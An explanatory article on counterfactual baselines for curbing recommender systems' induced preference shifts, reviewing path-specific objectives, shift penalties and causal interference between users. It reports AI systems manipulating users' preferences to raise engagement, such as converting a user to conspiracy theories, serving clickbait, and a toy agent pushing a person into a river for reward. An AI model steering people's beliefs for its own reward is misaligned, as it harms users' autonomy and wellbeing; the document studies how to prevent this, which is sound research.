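# Population-scale preference shaping and counterfactual baselines when users affect one another

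## What is a no-agent baseline, and what is it for?

A recommender system is software that picks which videos, posts, songs or products each user sees next, usually to increase clicks, watch time or return visits. Its choices also change its users. Someone who sees a lot of one kind of content may come to like it more, and software that learns from clicks can end up getting more of them as a result, even if no designer planned it. AI safety researchers call this an induced preference shift, meaning a change in a user's preferences caused by the system's policy, the rule it uses to pick its next action. Chatbots and AI companions raise the same worry.

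A no-agent baseline is an estimate of what a user would have been like had the system not acted on that user. One family of proposals for restraining systems that shape preferences compares this estimate with what the system brings about, and discounts or penalises the difference. Because a video platform that recommended no videos would be of little use, designers usually compute the baseline from a default policy, such as random recommendations. The baseline is harder to define when users influence one another, because what one person would have been like also depends on how the system treated other people. Two 2022 proposals that worked out the method for recommender systems do not address this complication.

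### Why a recommender gains by changing its users

A recommender system can get more engagement from some preferences than from others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons: a platform may hold more content for one taste than for another, and a strong liking for one kind of content may produce more engagement than a lukewarm liking for many. An example in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) suggests a third, that it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on. The incentive to change users' opinions exists only if the content influences those opinions and the changed opinions affect the score that training maximises. Any system trained on clicks over a period of time is likely to meet both conditions.

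Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with an imaginary user called Bob. Bob initially dislikes conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points the first time it pushes them at him. That first push also converts him, so the system gains 100 points for each later push. It breaks even over two steps and is 100 points ahead over three. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, even though Bob would not have wanted this at the start.

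Planning over a shorter horizon weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. In another of their examples, clickbait immediately raises a user's reward but later erodes trust. A system that plans only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, because the loss of trust falls outside its horizon.

The direct remedy would be to make the reward account for preference change. Ordinary engagement measures ignore it. As Carroll and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper, a system could completely overwrite a user's tastes and still score well so long as the user kept clicking. But somebody would then have to decide which preferences are good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, list several ways this can go wrong. There may be no defensible ranking of, say, political views, or it may be unethical to build one into a machine. Even if a ranking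 exists, nobody may trust the designers to write it down. The law may also forbid the reward, as it would if the system were influencing a market price in a way that amounted to manipulation.

A baseline lets the designer avoid ranking preferences. The designer only has to estimate how preferences would have developed otherwise, which is a causal question rather than a moral one. However, choosing what "otherwise" means raises the moral question again.

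### Scoring an action as if preferences had taken their default course

Farquhar and his co-authors call a part of the world *delicate state* if it is both subtle, meaning hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Their example is a person's political beliefs. They call the rest of the world *robust state*. In a recommender system, users' preferences might be delicate and their loyalty to the platform robust, on the view that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good.

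Their method uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows running from causes to effects and special nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. An agent has what they call an instrumental control incentive over a variable when it could do better or worse by steering that variable. According to an earlier theorem, a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. In Bob's case, the chain runs from recommendation to beliefs to points. To remove the incentive, they train the agent in a modified model where that chain is cut. The resulting training target is a *path-specific objective*, which counts only the effects of an action that do not run through the delicate state.

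In order, the designer does the following:

1. Divide the state into a robust part $s$ and a delicate part $z$.
2. Choose a default action $\bar a$, along with a policy for the steps after it.
3. Work out how $z$ would evolve if the agent took $\bar a$. Call that course $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$.
4. For each candidate action $a$, let the robust state respond to $a$ as it really would, but wherever the reward or the next robust state depends on $z$, put in the value from $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$.
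5. Train the agent on the total reward that comes out.

In symbols the agent maximises $\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},a}$: the return from taking $a$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards, with the delicate state on its default course. (The path-specific effect proper also subtracts the return under $\bar a$, but that is a constant and makes no difference to which action is best.)

Suppose a recommender shows a user one video a week. She clicks on a cooking video with probability 0.5 and on a political one with probability 0.3, but after seeing one political video she clicks on every later one. Neither cooking videos nor the default action changes her click probabilities. Over two weeks, two political videos produce 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3 expected clicks and two cooking videos produce 1.0, so an ordinary objective favours politics. The path-specific objective scores the second political video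 at 0.3 as well, because that would have been her click probability under the default action. The two political videos now score 0.6, and the two cooking videos still score 1.0. A longer horizon never reverses this order, because the objective gives no credit for the extra clicks that come from changing her interest.

The agent can still respond to changes that it did not set out to cause. Farquhar and colleagues show this in a toy world where an agent wants to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long way round is worth 1 point. The short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10. A path-specific agent computes its reward as if the person had stayed on the path, so the short way is worth nothing to it and it takes the long way for 1 point. Farquhar and colleagues then made the path-specific agent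 clumsy, with a one-in-ten chance of a random move at each step. When it knocked the person into the river by accident, it took the short way because the path was now clear. They also scored the agents with an 11-point penalty for pushing the person in, which a designer could write for such a simple world but not for preferences. The ordinary agent scored −1, the clumsy path-specific agent 0.9, and a path-specific agent that makes no random moves 1.

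Ordinary experiments cannot measure the quantities that the method needs, except for effects that take a single step. Over several steps, the same intermediate event passes on both the influence that should count and the influence that should not. For instance, what a user watched on Monday affects both her loyalty and her tastes on Tuesday. The objective has to treat Monday's viewing as a response to the real action for one of these effects and to the default action for the other, but only one of those actions can be taken. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the result can be estimated with a simulator, given an assumption about how the counterfactual worlds relate, and that in some cases milder assumptions would give bounds.

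This is why the designer's choice of default course for the delicate state matters so much. The paper proposes three ways to set it and tests all three in the recommender simulation.

| Way of filling in | Where the preferences come from | What the designer needs | Version in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | A trustworthy default policy, run forward | A simulator good enough for the whole system | Uniformly random recommendations |
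| State baseline | A rule for how preferences move from one step to the next | Knowledge of how they tend to drift | Each user type's favourite article type gains a little at every step |
| Fixed state | The preferences as they stood at the start | A record of the starting point, and reason to expect little change | Preferences as they were at the outset |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled of these and present the other two as heuristics for designers who lack a simulator. For all three, the filled-in value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action under evaluation, or the incentive returns. It also must not depend on the policy that the agent is currently learning, because the usual guarantees that training converges would then no longer hold.

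Farquhar and colleagues show that the framework also includes several older schemes against preference manipulation and reward tampering as special cases, and that all of them rely on an assumption their inventors had not stated. In one such scheme, designers learn a model of a person's preferences, freeze it and score the agent with the frozen copy, which amounts to the fixed-state option.

### Stability, and the drift that remained

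The unstated assumption is *stability*. A delicate state is stable if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. An agent with no incentive to steer people's preferences will still change them by accident, and if accidental changes are harmful, the agent is dangerous whatever its incentives. Farquhar and colleagues compare a delicate but stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet.

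One bad outcome from ordinary behaviour shows that a system is unstable, but no number of good outcomes proves that it is stable. Farquhar and colleagues call stability a contingent matter of degree. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and are influenced in many directions. They also note that this could fail if the content that interests a user most, given her current outlook, also radicalises her. A system would then radicalise her by helpfully showing her what interests her, even if it wasn't designed to radicalise anyone.

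Their main experiment is a small example of this. It uses an environment that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020, with ten types of user and ten types of article. A population of small neural networks recommends articles, and each network learns by gradient descent which topics users will click. A click earns a reward of 1 and makes that type of user more loyal, and so more likely to return. Users also grow more interested in whatever they see. At regular intervals the best-performing networks replace the worst, which favours recommenders whose users have become predictable. Farquhar and colleagues applied the path-specific objective to this selection step, computing each network's selection score as if the users' preferences had followed the default course.

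Across 100 random seeds, preferences drifted less from their starting point under all three versions than under ordinary training. The policy baseline did slightly better than the two heuristics. Accuracy fell only slightly, and training took less than 15% longer. The growth of loyalty did not change much, as they had intended, because they had classed loyalty as robust.

Preferences still drifted, even when the recommender learned nothing and recommended at random, because in this environment any exposure increases interest. An accurate recommender shows a user the same topic more often than a random one does, so accuracy speeds up the drift even without an incentive to cause it. Krueger and co-authors had earlier proposed shuffling recommenders between groups of users so that none can benefit from the users it has changed. Shuffling at first slowed both learning and drift, but later it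 improved accuracy, and preferences ended up further from where they had started. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is not enough to ensure safety in an unstable environment. They could not say which of the resulting preferences were better, because the method was meant to avoid that judgement.

The division of the state into robust and delicate parts is also a weak point. According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, a lack of incentive over one variable matters in practice only if no other variable serves as its proxy. Suppose a designer marks political opinion as delicate and viewing habits as robust. If habits track opinion closely, an agent that is free to shape habits will shape opinion too.

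### Charging for the shift itself

Carroll and colleagues (2022) accept that any recommender will influence its users, and they set out to measure how much before it is deployed. They define some preference changes that seem safe and treat distance from those as suspect. One candidate is no change from the user's initial preferences, which they call very crude. The other is what they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the way a user's tastes would develop if she could see and digest all the content there is, with no system choosing a small and biased sample. No such user exists, so they substitute a user who receives random recommendations.

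They represent preferences as a vector $u_t$ and an item of content as a vector $x_t$, and engagement is the product of the two, $\hat r_t = u_t^{\top} x_t$. To compare a policy $\pi$ with a safe course, they take the items that users chose under $\pi$ and score them twice, once by the preferences that users developed under $\pi$ and once by the preferences they would have had on the safe course:

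$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top}\left(u_t^{\pi} - u_t^{\text{safe}}\right)\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the user chose under $\pi$ at step $t$, $u_t^{\pi}$ is the user's preferences under $\pi$, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is their preferences under the safe course. $D$ is large when the policy has changed users so that they enjoy what it serves much more than they otherwise would have. Training then maximises engagement minus $\nu_1$ times $D$ measured against initial preferences, and minus $\nu_2$ times $D$ measured against natural preferences, meaning those the user would have developed under random recommendations. This equals $(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)$ times real engagement, plus $\nu_1$ times engagement scored by initial preferences, plus $\nu_2$ times engagement scored by natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight.

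The no-agent baseline has to be estimated from data. "Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" (Carroll et al., 2022) trains a model on logs of what a system offered and what users chose. The model infers a user's initial preferences from their log, then predicts how those preferences would change under random recommendations. Because the model observes only choices, the designer must assume a formula for how preferences turn into choices. The paper treats this assumption as nearly unavoidable. Earlier simulation studies assumed more, specifying the whole process of preference change by hand.

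They tested all this on artificial users whose tastes are points on a circle. The users start near 130 degrees, and there are two regions, at 80 and 270 degrees, where people choose less randomly and so yield more engagement. Users move towards preferences that they expect to be convenient, given what the system has been showing them. That rule, which the researchers adapted from economics, was hidden from the model, which learned from 7,500 of the 10,000 simulated histories. They compared a myopic recommender with one trained over a long horizon by reinforcement learning (RL), each with and without the penalty. The figures below are totals per simulated user, when training and scoring both had access to the true users:

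| | Myopic, no penalty | RL, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | RL, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement under actual preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Same items, initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Same items, natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the RL recommender got the most engagement and pushed users' preferences to one spot on the circle. Its recommendations scored −1.09 under the preferences users would have developed naturally, so people with those preferences would on balance have disliked them. The penalty cut the recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 and raised the summed score from 6.33 to 16.05.

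Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%, which would matter to a company that depends on engagement. The penalised system was trained to maximise the sum, so the large rise in the sum mostly shows that the training worked. The figures for initial and natural preferences, and the plots in which users stay closer to the natural course, are better evidence that the penalty worked as intended.

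$D$ can also be negative, so it does not measure how far preferences have moved. For the penalised RL policy, the gap from initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, which means the items would have pleased users more under their initial preferences than they did at the time. As a penalty, $D$ discourages only shifts that make the system's own recommendations more engaging, and it could even reward a shift that left users less satisfied. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could replace $D$.

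A real platform would have to train and score its recommender on the learned model, because it has no access to its users' true preferences. When they trained the RL recommender that way and scored it against the true users, the penalty still helped, with a sum of 15.52 against 3.36 without it. When they also scored it with the learned model, the penalised system still ranked higher. But the estimate for the unpenalised system was 7.17, more than twice its true score, while the estimate for the penalised one was nearly right at 15.15. The estimate was therefore least accurate for the recommender whose manipulation most needed to be detected. They also acknowledge that real users are surely more complicated, and that they built the environment so that an RL system would act on its incentive to manipulate, which not every real setting will allow.

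Random recommendations are also a poor substitute for having no agent. Under the random recommender, users in this simulation drifted towards the region opposite the one the other policies pushed them into. The drift under random recommendations in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment is the same phenomenon. A default policy also affects people, and calling its effects natural is a choice.

### An incentive removed, or a price on change

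Both proposals can compute a baseline from random recommendations, but they use it differently. The path-specific objective removes the reward for changing people but neither rewards nor penalizes change itself. The penalty applies to any departure from the baseline, whether it was a means to engagement or an accident.

A recommender might radicalise people by showing them what interests them most. A path-specific objective would not deter this, because the recommender isn't radicalising them as a means to anything. The penalty would deter it, provided that random recommendations would not have radicalised them too. Another recommender might bring someone round to jazz, to her lasting pleasure. A path-specific objective would allow this without rewarding the new enthusiasm, while the penalty would treat it like any other departure from the baseline. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that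 their approach will penalise some safe policies.

The penalty can also be too weak to stop the recommender from changing a user's preferences. Suppose the cooking and politics example runs for eight weeks with the three terms weighted equally. Eight political videos earn 7.3 expected clicks from the converted user and 2.4 under each of the two baselines, 12.1 in all, while eight cooking videos earn 4.0 on each of the three terms, or 12.0. The penalised recommender therefore converts her, and its advantage from doing so grows with a longer horizon. Heavier weights on the baselines would prevent this, and when $\nu_1+\nu_2$ reaches 1, real engagement drops out of the sum. The objective then resembles a path-specific one, though not exactly, because the user still picks items with her altered tastes.

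### Work on baselines since 2022

The main later developments have been theoretical. Carroll and colleagues returned to the subject in 2024 with a general model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, in which the system can change how a person evaluates things. Under their definition, a system influences someone if the probabilities of the different courses that person's evaluations could take differ from those under an inaction policy, which always does nothing. They classify both of the 2022 proposals as close to a single objective, natural shifts reward, which scores each action by the evaluations the person would have held at that time under inaction.

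They then compared this objective with seven others and found faults in all eight. Natural shifts reward does not aim to help anyone improve beyond how they would have developed anyway, and it can still lead to bad influence. Their example, adapted from Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who is not pursuing it and would hate the life if he had it. Left alone, he would go on wanting to be a poet. A system scored by that wish will therefore persuade him to become one and keep him at it, and he will be miserable. His case is also unstable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, because the harm is a side effect of serving the wish.

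Their stricter alternatives mostly lead to inaction. One forbids any departure from the natural course, and in most of their examples it permits only doing nothing. Another requires that every version of the person, influenced or not, prefer the system to inaction, and in some examples this too permits only inaction. They also concede that the do-nothing action is hard to define in practice, and they keep it as a tool for analysis.

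Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that the right baseline depends on the setting. Minimal intervention may be suitable in some contexts, but a human tutor may be a better comparison for an educational system. If a person is already heading towards addiction or violence, a no-intervention baseline is not enough, because respecting it would mean leaving the harm alone. They sketch a two-part limit on influence, which caps both the total gap between a person's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline policy, and the gap at any one moment. They report no experiments and leave open how to choose the baseline policy and set the limits. Their formula also compares averages, so a system that was equally likely to push someone in either of two opposite directions could count as having no influence.

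None of this work reports a trial of a baseline on a live platform. In the two 2022 simulations, a user's tastes respond to what the system shows but not to other users. Kanwal and Tran say the problem is harder with many users, whose preferences develop together through shared surroundings and social feedback, and they leave that case unsolved.

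## When does one user's baseline depend on other users?

A user's baseline depends on other users whenever the system's treatment of them changes what she would have been like if it had not treated her. Epidemiologists have known about this kind of dependence for a century, because vaccinating one person can protect others. Statisticians have since developed notation that shows exactly what a designer leaves out by considering each user separately.

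### Potential outcomes and the no-interference assumption

Suppose a platform has $n$ users. Let $z_i$ equal 1 if the system acts on user $i$, say by personalising her recommendations, and 0 if she gets the default policy. Let $\mathbf{z}_{-i}$ be the list of everyone else's treatments. *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens, 2019) writes user $i$'s outcome as $Y_i(z_i;\mathbf{z}_{-i})$. The outcome could be the strength of her interest in politics. Each value of $Y_i$ is a *potential outcome*, the outcome she would have under that assignment of treatments, although only one assignment ever happens.

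The *user-level baseline*, $Y_i(0;\mathbf{z}_{-i})$, is what one user would be like if the system had not acted on her but had treated everyone else as it actually did. The *population baseline*, $Y_i(0;\mathbf{0})$, is what she would be like if the system had acted on nobody.

The two are equal if other people's treatment makes no difference to her. The *no-interference assumption* is that, for any two lists $\mathbf{z}_{-i}$ and $\mathbf{z}'_{-i}$ of other people's treatments,

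$$Y_i(z_i;\mathbf{z}_{-i}) = Y_i(z_i;\mathbf{z}'_{-i}).$$

If we assume that a user's outcome doesn't depend on which treatments other users receive, each user has only two potential outcomes, $Y_i(0)$ and $Y_i(1)$. The statistician David Cox stated this assumption in 1958. Donald Rubin made it part of his stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA) in 1980, alongside the requirement that each treatment be well defined. Without the assumption, each user could have a different outcome under every possible assignment of treatments, and with 21 users there are more than two million possible assignments.

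Sävje and colleagues observe that the assumption is so habitual that researchers often leave it unstated. The 2022 recommender simulations relied on it too.

### Two answers to "this user without the system"

Imagine a platform whose system promotes political videos. Ana uses it, and so do her friends, who talk to her about what they watch. Her interest in politics depends on whom the system acts on:

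| Whom the system acts on | Potential outcome | Ana's interest in politics |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $Y(0;\mathbf{0})$ | 0 |
| Everyone except Ana | $Y(0;\mathbf{1})$ | 3 |
| Everyone | $Y(1;\mathbf{1})$ | 5 |

Two different numbers describe Ana without the system. If the system had left only Ana alone, her interest in politics would be 3, because her friends would still have brought politics to her. This is her user-level baseline. If the system had left everyone alone, her interest would be 0, which is her population baseline.

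Hudgens and Halloran gave the differences between such outcomes their standard form in 2008, building on definitions that Halloran and Struchiner had published in 1995:

| Effect | What changes | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Only her own treatment | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Spillover | Only other people's treatment | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Total | Her treatment and everyone else's | 5 − 0 = 5 |

The total effect is the sum of the direct and spillover effects. The direct effect depends on what other users receive, so a complete statement of it must specify that too. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2014), in *Causal Diagrams for Interference*, call the direct effect the unit-level effect because "direct effect" already has a different meaning in the study of causes that work through intermediate steps.

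The *overall effect* compares the average outcome across everyone, treated or not, under two plans. Suppose all users are like Ana, and the platform goes from serving nobody to serving a random 90% of them. If leaving out the other 10% barely weakens the spillover, average interest rises from 0 to about 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8.

Untreated people can differ just as much in practice. Aronow, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data*, discuss a cash-transfer experiment that Haushofer and Shapiro ran in Kenya. They chose villages at random and gave about $400 to a random half of the households in each. Three years later, recipients consumed $235 a month on average, their neighbours who had received nothing consumed $188, and households in villages without transfers consumed $217. The direct effect is $47, the spillover effect −$29 and the total effect $18. Using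 the neighbours as the baseline therefore gives an estimate more than twice as large as using households in villages without transfers. Average consumption across the treated villages was $211, slightly below the $217 elsewhere, so the overall effect was close to zero.

Aronow and colleagues add that these figures describe villages where half the households received money, and may not apply if every household did. Which households received it may also matter. If two business partners live in one village, and their business earns more per dollar as they invest more, paying both of them could have a different effect from paying one of them and a stranger. So the question of what a person would be like without her own treatment may have many more than two answers.

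Researchers usually make this manageable with an *exposure mapping*, a rule that sorts the possible combinations of people's treatments into a few conditions. A simple mapping uses only whether a person was treated and whether at least one of her direct contacts was, which gives four conditions. The mapping has to be right about who can influence whom. If people are also influenced by friends of friends, this mapping counts some of them as unexposed when they are not, so their outcomes are a poor estimate of the population baseline.

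### Whether interference moves the baseline

Ana's friends raised her interest in politics even when the system left her alone. Interference can also be limited to the people the system acts on. For example, the system might recommend a political discussion group that Ana could not find on her own and that is lively only if the system has sent other people there too.

| | Nobody treated | Only others treated | Only Ana treated | Everyone treated |
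|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends talk to Ana about politics | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Ana can join the group only through the system | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

In the discussion-group case, the user-level baseline and the population baseline are both 0, so a designer who compares Ana with her user-level baseline finds the full change of 5. Other people's treatment affects the size of that change, because the system would have changed her by only 2 had it acted on her alone, but it does not affect her baseline.

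Ogburn and VanderWeele's definition of the spillover effect allows for this, because it fixes the person's own treatment at any level and varies everyone else's. With Ana untreated, the spillover is 3 in the conversation case and 0 in the group case. With Ana treated, it is 3 in both. *Degree of Interference* (Ohnishi, Karmakar and Sabbaghi, 2023) uses the term "pure spillover effect" for the effect on an untreated person, compared with a world where nobody is treated. The two baselines differ by this effect.

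The difference matters for the path-specific objective, which requires a default course for preferences that does not depend on the action being evaluated. In the conversation case, Ana's user-level baseline meets this requirement for the videos the system shows Ana, but not for the videos it shows her friends.

### What an ordinary randomised experiment estimates

Platforms often measure the effect of a system by switching it on for a random set of users and comparing them with the rest. If users don't affect one another, the difference between the groups estimates the average treatment effect, the average of $Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)$. With interference, this average has no single value, because the effect of treating one person can depend on who else is treated.

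Sävje and colleagues define a replacement, the *expected average treatment effect*. To compute it, hold everyone else's treatment fixed, switch one user's treatment from 0 to 1 and note the change in her outcome. Do the same for every user and average the changes. Then average again over all the assignments that the experiment's randomisation could have produced:

$$\tau_{\text{EATE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(Y_i(1;\mathbf{Z}_{-i}) - Y_i(0;\mathbf{Z}_{-i})\Big)\right]$$

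Here $\mathbf{Z}_{-i}$ is the random list of everyone else's treatments. Without interference, the formula gives the ordinary average treatment effect.

Suppose everyone on the platform is like Ana in the conversation case, and the spillover grows in proportion to the share of other people treated. In a test on half the users, interest averages 1.5 among the untreated and 3.5 among the treated. The platform's analysts find an effect of 2, which is the direct effect. They can't tell from this comparison that all of the untreated users' 1.5 came from the treated half, or that switching the system on for everyone would raise average interest by 5.

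A test's estimate can also depend on the share of users it treats. Suppose the system would change Ana by 1 if it acted on her alone, while the other three numbers stay the same. If the treated and untreated outcomes both rise linearly with the share of other people treated, the estimated effect is 1.05 when the test treats 5% of users, 1.5 when it treats half, and 1.95 when it treats 95%.

Sävje and colleagues prove that the usual estimators converge on the expected average treatment effect as the sample grows, provided that the average amount of interference grows slowly enough, even if researchers don't know who affects whom. This partly justifies the estimates from many earlier experiments, such as studies of voter mobilisation that ignored conversations between voters. However, the usual confidence intervals can mislead because they generally leave out the extra uncertainty caused by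 interference. Sävje and colleagues also cite a proof by Basse and Airoldi that, under similar conditions, no estimator reliably converges on the difference between treating everyone and treating no one, even when researchers know who affects whom.

The way an experiment assigns treatment can distort the comparison further. Suppose an experimenter sorts users into pairs of friends and treats exactly one friend in each pair, and that a user's own treatment does nothing to her interest while her friend's treatment raises it by 3. Every treated user then has an untreated friend and scores 0, and every untreated user has a treated friend and scores 3. The difference between treated and untreated users is −3, although no user's own treatment affects her. Sävje and colleagues show that the average direct effect as Hudgens and Halloran defined it can mislead in this way, because it compares two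 groups whose friends received different treatments. The note *Interpretation of the individual effect under treatment spillover* mentions similar doubts among other researchers about whether that quantity always has a causal meaning.

### A causal graph for two users

The notation records that Ana's friends affect her but not how they do it. Ogburn and VanderWeele use causal graphs to show the mechanism. Below, $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the system's treatment of Ana and of her friend Ben, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are their interest in politics, and every line runs from left to right:

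```
Direct interference  Contagion

A1 ------> Y1        A1 --> Y1(early) ------> Y1(late)
    \   /                              \   /
      X                                  X
    /   \                              /   \
A2 ------> Y2        A2 --> Y2(early) ------> Y2(late)
```

In *direct interference*, Ana's treatment affects Ben without first changing her own outcome. For example, the system shows Ana a political video and she forwards it to Ben, whether or not it interests her. In *contagion*, Ana's treatment changes her outcome, which then changes Ben's. For example, she becomes more interested in politics and talks about it more, and Ben becomes interested too. Both can happen at once.

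Whether an effect counts as direct interference or contagion depends partly on what researchers measure. Ogburn and VanderWeele imagine a household where one person receives cooking classes, nutritional advice and coupons for fresh produce, and the other also starts eating better. If the outcome is cholesterol, this is direct interference, since one person's cholesterol presumably doesn't affect another's. If the outcome is a healthy diet, it is contagion, because one person's diet has changed the other's. Similarly, if a designer records Ana's political opinions but not her viewing habits, influence that passes from her habits to Ben will look like direct interference.

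A graph of contagion needs the extra columns because two outcomes at the same moment cannot cause each other. Ogburn and VanderWeele's graph for flu follows each person's infections day by day through a 180-day season. Researchers who see only the season totals have to represent the missing days with an unobserved variable. If they left it out and drew arrows directly from each person's vaccination to the other's total, the graph would imply that the two totals were unrelated once both vaccinations were known, which is false when the two people can infect each other.

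According to *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025), data from a single point in time can show that people's outcomes are statistically dependent but cannot identify contagion as a causal process. Friends' outcomes can also be alike because of causes they share. Aronow and colleagues include a variable for such causes in their graph and warn that they make it hard to separate contagion from other kinds of spillover. If a platform surveyed Ana and Ben once and found that they had similar politics, it would not know whether either had influenced the other.

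In 2012, VanderWeele and two co-authors divided a vaccine's spillover effect into two parts. A vaccine may protect other people by preventing the vaccinated person from catching the disease, which is the contagion effect. It may also make her less likely to pass the disease on if she does catch it, which is the infectiousness effect. Similarly, a recommender might leave Ana's interest in politics unchanged but give her clips that are easy to share. Comparing Ana with her own baseline would then show no change, even though Ben's interest rose because of what the system had shown her.

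Separating these two effects requires strong assumptions. The vaccine researchers assumed that each person could catch the disease only once, and that the second person could catch it only from the first, as might be true of someone who never left the house. Neither assumption fits political interest, which can rise and fall repeatedly and which Ben can pick up from many people.

Ogburn and VanderWeele describe a third mechanism, *allocational interference*, in which the treatment itself puts people into groups. Their examples include assigning children to classrooms, where pupils may motivate or distract one another. A platform does something similar when it suggests communities to join. To compute a baseline, its designers would have to remove the recommended posts and also decide who would have met whom without the system.

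### Changing the model for one person and for everyone

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, reach the same problem from machine learning. They study predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank may charge a higher interest rate to someone it expects to default, and the higher rate may make default more likely. Most of their analysis assumes that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else, and they note that this is common in their field. They then state what goes wrong if it does:

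$$\mathbb{E}[Y_i \mid X_i = x, \mathrm{do}(f = f_{\text{new}})] \neq \mathbb{E}[Y_i \mid X_i = x, \mathrm{do}(\hat{Y}_i = f_{\text{new}}(x))]$$

Here $X_i$ is what the model knows about person $i$, $\hat{Y}_i$ is its prediction for her, $Y_i$ is her actual outcome, and $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$ means that someone sets a value by intervening. On the left, the company replaces the old model with $f_{\text{new}}$ for everyone. On the right, it changes only person $i$'s prediction, to the value the new model would give her. She gets the same prediction either way, but on the left her friends' predictions change as well, so the whole list from above changes rather than just $z_i$.

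Mendler-Dünner and colleagues work out an example with people who are connected to one another and similar. Each person's outcome depends on her own prediction and on the average prediction $G_i$ among her neighbours in the network:

$$Y_i = g(X_i) + \alpha \hat{Y}_i + \beta G_i$$

Suppose neighbours are so alike that $G_i$ always equals $\hat{Y}_i$, an extreme case of homophily. An analyst who has data from a model that served everyone, but no information about the network, will find that each extra point of prediction raises the outcome by $\alpha+\beta$, which is the correct effect of changing the model for everyone. An analyst who changes one person's prediction at a time will find only $\alpha$, and so will underestimate that effect.

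They assume $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, so spillover is weaker than the direct effect. In Ana's case $\alpha$ would be 2 and $\beta$ would be 3, but the argument works the same way. The result is algebraic rather than a finding about real people, and the paper's simulations contain no interference.

This also affects baselines that designers estimate from a platform's logs, as Carroll and colleagues did in their 2022 simulation. Suppose that some groups of friends on Ana's platform saw a lot of political content and others saw little, and that friends always saw similar amounts. A model trained on these logs without information about friendships would attribute all 5 points to each user's own recommendations. It would therefore predict 0 for Ana without recommendations, whereas a designer who withheld the system from Ana alone would find 3. The designer using the logs would have wanted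 the user-level baseline but got the population baseline. If friends' exposure had been only partly alike, the estimate would have fallen between the two.

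## How does influence pass from users to other people?

In the earlier example, Ana's friends passed on the system's influence by talking to her. People also follow what they see is popular, and they adjust to what they believe others consider normal. A platform that acts on only some of its users can start all three processes.

Only some studies of these routes provide evidence about baselines. To show that a user-level baseline has moved, a study has to compare people the system did not act on, but whose contacts it did, with similar people whose contacts it did not act on either. If everyone in a study used the system, their influence on one another may not have changed their baselines, as in the discussion-group case.

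### Conversation and imitation

Suppose the system has made Ben more interested in politics. When he talks to Ana, he gives her news and arguments that she would not have come across alone. She may change her mind because the arguments are good, or because she likes Ben and wants to agree with him. She may also imitate him without hearing any argument, for example by going to a meeting because he went. Both conversation and imitation are forms of contagion, as in the causal graphs above.

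Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) measured this kind of spread in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, they divided all adult American users who opened Facebook into three groups at random:

- About 60 million saw a message at the top of their feed that encouraged them to vote. It had a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of the users who had clicked it, and the faces of up to six friends who had.
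- About 611,000 saw the same message without the faces.
- About 613,000 saw no message.

The researchers also matched 6.3 million users to public voting records, because users could click the button without having voted. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users who saw the message with faces than among those who saw no message. The message without faces made no measurable difference.

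Bond and colleagues estimated the effect on friends by comparing the friends of users who had seen the faces with the friends of users who had seen nothing. Because they randomly chose what each user saw, similarity between friends can't explain the difference. They ranked friendships by how often the two people interacted on the site and counted the most active ones as close, using a cut-off they call arbitrary. The average user had about 10 close friends and 139 others.

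The table gives the increase in each behaviour, in percentage points. The control group had nothing to click, so the effect of a user's own message on the two kinds of click is relative to users who saw the message without faces.

| Behaviour | User's own message | Message to one close friend | Message to one other friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, according to public records | 0.39 | 0.224 | None detected |
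| Clicking "I Voted" | 2.08 | 0.099 | 0.011 |
| Clicking the link to polling places | 0.26 | 0.012 | None detected |

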